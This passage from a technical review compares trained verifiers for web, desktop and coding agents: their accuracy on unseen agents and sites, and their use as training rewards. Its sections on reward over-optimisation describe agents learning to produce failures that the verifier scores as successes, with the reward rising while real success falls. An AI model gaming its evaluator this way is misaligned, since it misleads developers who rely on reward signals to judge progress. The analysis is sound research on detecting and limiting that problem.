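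*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, by putting more knowledge of websites into a model's weights. It trains a model to predict how each candidate action will change the page, so that a verifier can compare the predicted results. This addresses another common error of Web-Shepherd's, misjudging what an action will do. In one case, Web-Shepherd gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the required information. The paper tests the predictions on the five WebArena sites that supplied the training data, so their accuracy on new sites is unknown.

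### New agents

Kim and colleagues also used Web-Shepherd to guide two agents on WebArena-Lite. At each step, the agent proposed five actions and took the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. With the larger Web-Shepherd model, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 31.5% to 39.4% for GPT-4o. Some of the wrong actions in the verifier's training data came from GPT-4o-mini but none came from GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o test involved both a new policy and new websites.

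GPT-4o solved 13 more of the 165 tasks. It improved on four of the five sites but solved three fewer of GitLab's 32 tasks. When GPT-4o-mini chose among GPT-4o's actions instead, the success rate fell to 26.7%, so the gain did not come merely from having a second model choose.

Xue and colleagues tested more agents, but their system, WebJudge, is only partly fine-tuned. It works in three steps. A language model lists the task's key requirements, a model scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and a language model gives a verdict based on the requirements, the actions and the most relevant screenshots. The fine-tuned model, WebJudge-7B, handles only the second step, and a general model such as GPT-4o or o4-mini still gives the verdict. On unfamiliar trajectories, WebJudge-7B can therefore fail only by keeping the wrong screenshots or describing them badly.

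They trained it on attempts by three agents and tested it on attempts by those three and three others, all on Online-Mind2Web. In the table, "untrained" means WebJudge with o4-mini doing all three steps. The last two columns are calculated from the published success and agreement rates.

| Agent | In training data | Success rate, human labels | Agreement, WebJudge-7B | Agreement, untrained | Successes accepted by WebJudge-7B | Failures accepted by WebJudge-7B |
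|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | Yes | 30.7% | 86.0% | 85.3% | 73% | 8% |
| Browser Use | Yes | 30.0% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 71% | 4% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Yes | 29.0% | 89.7% | 87.0% | 77% | 5% |
| Agent-E | No | 28.0% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 74% | 7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | No | 56.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 79% | 9% |
| OpenAI Operator | No | 61.3% | 86.3% | 83.7% | 87% | 15% |

WebJudge-7B agreed with the human labels on 88.0% of attempts by the three agents used in its training and 86.0% of attempts by the other three. The untrained version's agreement fell further, from 87.2% to 84.1%, so the drop comes from the new agents' attempts being harder to judge, not from the choice of training agents. All six agents worked on the same websites, so this comparison doesn't test agreement on new sites.

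How often WebJudge-7B accepts an agent's failures seems to depend more on the agent's strength than on whether the agent appeared in the training data. It accepted 15% of Operator's failures but only 4% to 8% of those by the four weaker agents, including Agent-E, the only one of the four missing from the training data. The untrained version similarly accepted 17% of Operator's failures and 5% to 10% of the weaker agents'. Both results fit the hypothesis that strong models make errors that are harder to detect. WebJudge-7B also accepted more of the stronger agents' successes, so part of the effect is greater leniency toward stronger agents overall, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests of single answers.

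Results from Rosset and colleagues seem at first to offer much stronger support. They ran Fara-7B and a GPT-5 agent on the same three benchmarks and compared each benchmark's usual judge with their Universal Verifier. WebJudge, the usual judge for Online-Mind2Web, accepted 23% of the Fara-7B attempts that the Universal Verifier rejected and 49% of the rejected GPT-5 attempts. The usual judges for the other two benchmarks also accepted a larger share of the rejected attempts from GPT-5 than from Fara-7B (72% versus 60%, and 49% versus 25%).

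But some of those rejected attempts were probably successes. On the human-labelled Online-Mind2Web attempts, the Universal Verifier rejected 31% of successes and accepted 8% of failures. If these rates hold for both agents, about 40% of the GPT-5 attempts it rejected were really successes, compared with about 5% of Fara-7B's, because GPT-5 succeeds more often. If WebJudge accepted 88% of those successes, as it did with the human-labelled ones, it would have accepted about 23% of GPT-5's real failures and 20% of Fara-7B's, which is hardly a difference. Operator's failures are better evidence because people labelled them.

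A verifier that was never trained for the task can also judge poorly. On attempts by Fara-7B, the untrained WebJudge agreed with the human labels only 64% of the time and accepted 40% of the failed attempts. Only about one attempt in six succeeded, so rejecting every attempt would have matched the labels about 84% of the time. Replacing WebJudge's underlying model, o4-mini, with GPT-5.2 raised agreement to 74%.

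Part of this decline probably reflects stricter labels. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. Such disagreements matter because researchers now use these judges to measure progress. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), for example, used WebJudge-7B to score its agents on 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks.

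### New websites and new agents together

AgentRewardBench is a common test bed for web-agent judges. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted sites, and VisualWebArena's tasks also require interpreting images. AssistantBench uses the live web, while WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, all in the same scaffold. Experts marked whether each attempt succeeded, had side effects or repeated actions without making progress. In a sample where each attempt had two annotators, the annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

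The main measure is precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded. None of the 12 language-model judges that Lù and colleagues tested exceeded 70% overall. The best, GPT-4o reading the final accessibility tree, reached 69.8%, but its precision ranged from 94.6% on WorkArena to 63.0% on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++. The benchmarks' hand-written rules had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

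Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge-7B on these trajectories, where the agents and most or all of the websites were new to it. Its precision was 75.7%, compared with 73.7% for the untrained WebJudge using GPT-4o and 82.0% using o4-mini. The trained screenshot selector therefore worked about as well on new sites and agents as general models did.

Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so it is a poor guide to where a judge works best. For three of the benchmarks, the published rates are detailed enough to recover the underlying counts. The last column gives the factor by which WebJudge-7B's acceptance multiplies the odds of success:

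| Benchmark | Attempts that succeeded | Precision | Successes accepted | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | 77.5% | 72% | 5.5 |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | 66.7% | 58% | 5.0 |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | 70.0% | 27% | 13 |

WebJudge-7B has lower precision on WorkArena++ than on WebArena, but its acceptance of an attempt is much stronger evidence of success on WorkArena++. The factor of 13 is rough because it accepted only 20 attempts there. It also rejected nearly three-quarters of the successful attempts. That might not matter to a developer collecting good trajectories for training, but it would matter to one measuring an agent's success rate.

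Xue and colleagues also report that WebJudge-7B's estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 6.0 points on average. It misjudged many individual attempts, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in these estimates. On WebArena, it estimated an overall success rate of 36% when the true rate was 38%, although about 19% of its verdicts were wrong.

Sun and colleagues provide the main 2026 result for verifiers trained to produce the whole verdict. They built their OS-Shepherd models by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters on 96,600 judgments, without new human labels. Several strong judges scored each trajectory, and only trajectories on which nearly all the judges agreed were kept. The team then used reinforcement learning on cases where an agent had not completed the task but its record looked successful.

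On 1,019 new trajectories with human labels, training raised the share of failures that the smaller model caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 98.9% to 86.6%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, rose from 79.4% to 86.3%, so the model became better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter. The larger model did no better, at 85.6%. On the 284 hardest trajectories, the smaller model's balanced accuracy was only 61.9%, up from 55.9% before training.

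Sun and colleagues also tested OS-Shepherd on OSWorld (desktop software), AndroidWorld (phone apps) and WebArena. Its training included no tasks or trajectories from these benchmarks. It agreed with the benchmarks' own checks more often than any other open judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and about as often as leading commercial models on WebArena. They conclude that its resistance to false successes carries over to new benchmarks.

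However, training may have mostly made the model stricter on these benchmarks. Balanced accuracy reportedly stayed roughly flat, while the model caught more failures and accepted somewhat fewer successes. Raising the threshold on an untrained judge's score could have a similar effect without changing how it ranks trajectories.

These tests differ in what they keep out of the training data:

| Test | New websites or applications | New agents |
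|---|---|---|
| Pan, Shen and colleagues' predictor, held-out categories | Yes | No |
| Web-Shepherd, Mind2Web steps from new websites and domains | Yes | Mostly no |
| Web-Shepherd, guiding GPT-4o on WebArena-Lite | Yes | Yes |
| WebJudge-7B, three held-out agents on Online-Mind2Web | No | Yes |
| WebJudge-7B on AgentRewardBench | Mostly or entirely | Yes |
| OS-Shepherd on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena | Yes | No, same model families |

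Only the two Web-Shepherd tests measure how well a verifier chooses between alternatives in the same situation. In the other tests, the verifier judges attempts one at a time, mostly from different tasks, so these tests share the weakness of pooled AUC. The only evidence that a trained verifier makes better choices when both the website and the agent are new is therefore GPT-4o's 13 additional tasks.

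Researchers could extend these tests to desktop software with existing data. According to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), CUARewardBench contains OSWorld trajectories by seven agents in ten categories of software, with labels for important good and bad actions. That is enough variety to train a verifier on some agents and categories and test it on the rest.

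## Verifiers as a training reward, when the agent keeps changing

In the tests so far, the verifier judged a new agent that did not change during the test. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a batch of tasks, the verifier scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each batch therefore differs slightly from the last, and after many updates the attempts may look quite unlike those the verifier was trained on.

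Using a verifier as a training reward is a harder test of it than switching to another developer's model. Another model may or may not make the kinds of mistakes that the verifier overrates, but training makes those mistakes more common because they earn a high reward.

### How a verifier's errors enter the update

The simplest form of reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights in the direction

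average over attempts of r(τ) × ∇ log π(τ)

where τ is a trajectory, r(τ) is its reward, and ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that trajectory more likely. Ideally the reward would be c(τ), which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Using a verifier's score instead adds an error of

average over attempts of [r(τ) − c(τ)] × ∇ log π(τ)

Many current methods compare each attempt with others at the same task. Shum and colleagues, who used SWE-RM as a reward, sampled 16 attempts per task and replaced r(τ) with

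advantage = (reward − mean reward on this task) / standard deviation of rewards on this task

A verifier that misranks attempts can reverse a training update. If a task has one successful and one failed attempt, their advantages are equal and opposite, however close the scores are. When the failure scores higher, the update makes it more likely and the success less likely. A verifier with a within-task AUC of 0.8 would reverse the update for one such pair in five. Shum and colleagues estimate the share of reversed pairs from the pooled AUC, but nearly all the pairs in that figure are attempts at different tasks, which the advantage formula never compares.

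Miscalibration harms training only when it differs between attempts at the same task. For example, halving every score would change the calibration error but not the advantages. A perfectly calibrated verifier can also give a useless reward. If it gave every attempt its task's success rate, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. This is a counterexample to Shum and colleagues' argument that a perfectly calibrated score gives the correct update on average.

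Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small errors. If every attempt at a task fails, a reward based only on whether the tests pass produces no update. But a verifier that scores those failures between 0.02 and 0.05 produces a full-sized update towards the highest-scoring ones.

A small calculation shows how training can make a rare verifier error dominant. Suppose 25% of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 73% fail and score 0.2, and 2% fail but score 0.95. If training penalises distance from the starting policy, the best policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(λ × score), then rescales the total to 100%. A larger λ means a weaker penalty.

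| λ | Successes | Ordinary failures | Overrated failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 25% | 73% | 2% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 76% | 11% | 13% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 73% | 1% | 26% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 38% | 0% | 62% | 0.89 |

The average score keeps rising while the success rate rises and then falls. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

### Reward over-optimisation

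Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall for single answers to text prompts. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labelled pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gold score R followed

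R = d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n answers

R = d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning

where α sets the initial gain and β the later damage. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) in the first case and at d = exp(α/β − 1) in the second.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers may always be better in the proxy's training data but stop being better beyond the lengths that data covers. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons its reward model learned from, a question the original formulas leave open.

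The formulas suggest why a verifier can be good at selection and bad as a reward. The KL divergence from choosing the best of n answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 2.5 for 32 answers and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. Best@32 therefore tests a verifier only near the original policy, and two verifiers that are equally good there may differ greatly further away. (The comparison is rough, since Gao and colleagues warn that the same KL divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.)

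### Two verifiers with equal selection gains

Shum and colleagues observed such a difference with coding agents. They compared the two early verifiers from the section on training data, A (trained on mixed data) and B (trained on off-policy data alone). A and B had selection gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with A as the reward led to steady improvement, while training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

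A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, A gave successes high scores and failures low ones. B gave some successes low scores and some failures high ones, so the scores of the two groups overlapped.

Shum and colleagues conclude that a reward needs good AUC and calibration as well as a good selection gain. Their experiment shows that selection gain alone is not enough to predict success in training. It doesn't isolate the reason, because the two verifiers' training sets differed in policy mixture, task sources and class ratio. Unfamiliar agent behaviour is a plausible reason that training with verifier B collapsed, but so is the high share of failures in B's training data. The paper shows only one training curve per verifier, so we also can't tell how often training with B would collapse.

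### Tests, a verifier, or both

The main experiment used the finished SWE-RM. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Shum and colleagues had first fine-tuned on agent trajectories. It attempted tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench in OpenHands. The combined reward was:

- 1 + score if the patch passed the tests
- score if the attempt finished but the patch failed
- −0.5 + score if the attempt did not finish

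Since the verifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, a passing attempt never gets a lower reward than a failing one. The verifier therefore mainly ranks attempts with the same test result.

With this reward, the trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% when tests alone supplied the reward. The difference is 15 tasks. If the two agents had different outcomes on 100 tasks, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10, so this result alone is only moderate evidence. The agents also attempted four other benchmarks:

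| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The agent trained with the combined reward scored highest on all four benchmarks, 1.5 to 2.5 points above the one trained with tests alone. This consistency makes it more likely that the agent is better. It is weaker evidence that a second training run would give the same result, because all four benchmarks tested the same trained agents.

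SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, which matters for tasks that have no tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster improvement at first than tests did, but a weaker final result. Shum and colleagues attribute the early speed to SWE-RM's continuous scores and the weaker finish to its errors.

The agent trained with the poorly calibrated verifier did far worse than the one trained with tests alone, scoring 12.0% against 20.0% on SWE-bench Live and half the success rate on Terminal Bench. This was a third verifier, separate from A and B, with a selection gain that Shum and colleagues call comparable. It was trained on 5,000 off-policy attempts at SWE-rebench tasks, about a twentieth of SWE-RM's data. Its low AUC and narrow training data are at least as likely as its calibration to explain the poor results, since an error shared equally by all the scores would have cancelled out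 when the advantages were computed.

SWE-RM succeeded with a changing policy but was not tested on new task sources, because its training data came from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench too. The verifier and the policy also started from the same base model. The run did not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, so such a penalty can't explain why training stayed stable.

### Frozen verifiers as computer and web agents improve

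*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a frozen verifier while training changed a desktop agent. The verifier can inspect the computer after the agent finishes. One model, the Judge, lists conditions for success and decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, a second model, the Probe, opens menus and files to check. The Judge was trained on attempts by four agents on OSWorld, labelled by the benchmark's own checks. The researchers then froze it and used its verdicts to train one of those agents, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

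During this training, the Judge's verdicts matched the benchmark's checks on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 77.8% in a separate run with an untrained Judge. The trained Judge's lead was 4.2 points in the first half of training and 3.2 in the second, so most of it lasted as the agent changed. The comparison is imperfect because each Judge scored the attempts of the agent it was helping to train.

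The trained Judge still disagreed with the checks on 18.6% of attempts. Most of these errors were accepted failures, which are more dangerous than rejected successes because training then reinforces them. Rejected successes account for at most 4.6 percentage points and unresolved verdicts for at most 0.4, leaving at least 13.6 points of accepted failures.

The shift was probably mild, since the agent improved only a little. Before training, it solved 43.9% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts. This rose to 47.1% with the trained Judge and to 45.7%, or four fewer tasks, with the untrained one. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept the 74 tasks that required several applications out of the agent's training. The agent solved 13 of these before training, 17 with the trained Judge and 15 with the untrained one.

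An earlier web agent changed much more during training. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a verifier that took the instruction, the agent's actions and the final page as input, and was right about 80% of the time. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B, solved 20.6% of WebArena-Lite after learning from demonstrations and 42.4% after reinforcement learning. The benchmark's own rules determined success, so the gain was real, and a verifier that is wrong about one attempt in five can evidently still support a large improvement.

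It may have helped that the verifier's training data included attempts from WebRL and some competing methods, with labels from the benchmark's reward functions. It may also have helped that, in each phase of training, Qi and colleagues limited how far the policy could move from the previous phase's policy. Results got worse when they made this limit very weak, which they attribute to overfitting to the current phase's data.

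The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) credits WebRL's use of on-policy trajectories with reducing the mismatch between verifier and policy. WebRL's ablation experiments do not measure that benefit, because they removed its memory of past successes, its limit on policy change and its method of generating tasks, but not the verifier's on-policy data. The survey still lists the reliability of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

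### Retraining the verifier along the way

The formula for over-optimisation also predicts how much retraining should help. Suppose a developer divides training into k rounds and collects fresh labels for a new reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The benefit over a single frozen model is therefore βd log k. Going from one model to two helps as much as going from two to four, and retraining helps most when the policy moves far or the verifier is fragile. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances being additive. They expect it to fail when rounds become very short.

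Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, compared a frozen verifier with one that they updated at every training step. The verifier judges each action three times, giving +1 or −1 each time. The policy's reward for the action is

step reward = outcome + average of the three judgments

where the outcome is +1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. The verifier's own reward for each judgment is the step reward multiplied by that judgment. For example, if an action in a successful attempt receives +1, +1 and −1, the step reward is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The two positive judgments earn 4/3 each and the negative one earns −4/3, so the verifier moves towards the outcome.

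| Success rate | Before training | Frozen verifier | Verifier updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, task categories used in training | 40.4% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| OSWorld, held-out categories | 16.1% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| ALFWorld (a text game), rooms seen in training | 39.0% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| ALFWorld, rooms not seen in training | 44.9% | 59.3% | 61.8% |

Updating the verifier improved all four results, but the gains on OSWorld were only about three tasks out of 230 and less than one out of 139. On ALFWorld they were about six out of 140 and three out of 134. Training with the frozen verifier accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained agent.

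This comparison probably understates how much retraining can help a verifier that supplies the whole reward, because both policies also received the true outcome, which limited the damage from a bad verifier. The update rule compares the three judgments of an action with one another, so when all three agree, none of them changes. It therefore won't correct a verifier that consistently approves an action that leads to failure, which is the kind of error that training reinforces most.

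In another run, Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a policy only on the step scores of a verifier they had already improved in this way. That policy did better than one trained only on true outcomes. This is encouraging for tasks without an automatic check, but training the verifier had required such checks.

Wu and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use the current policy as its own judge, so the judge changes whenever the policy does and needs no new labels. The judge compares the debugging behaviour of attempts at the same task with the same test result, and its preferences become a small bonus that can't move a failed attempt above a successful one. They report consistent improvements on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live with 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies. A judge that shares the policy's weights may also miss the same flaws, but the tests limit how much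 harm this can do.

A search found no study that retrains a separate verifier while a coding agent learns to work in repositories and compares the result with that of using a frozen verifier. Verifier B would be a good one to test first. If retraining it on the policy's latest attempts prevented the collapse, unfamiliar behaviour would become a much more likely cause.
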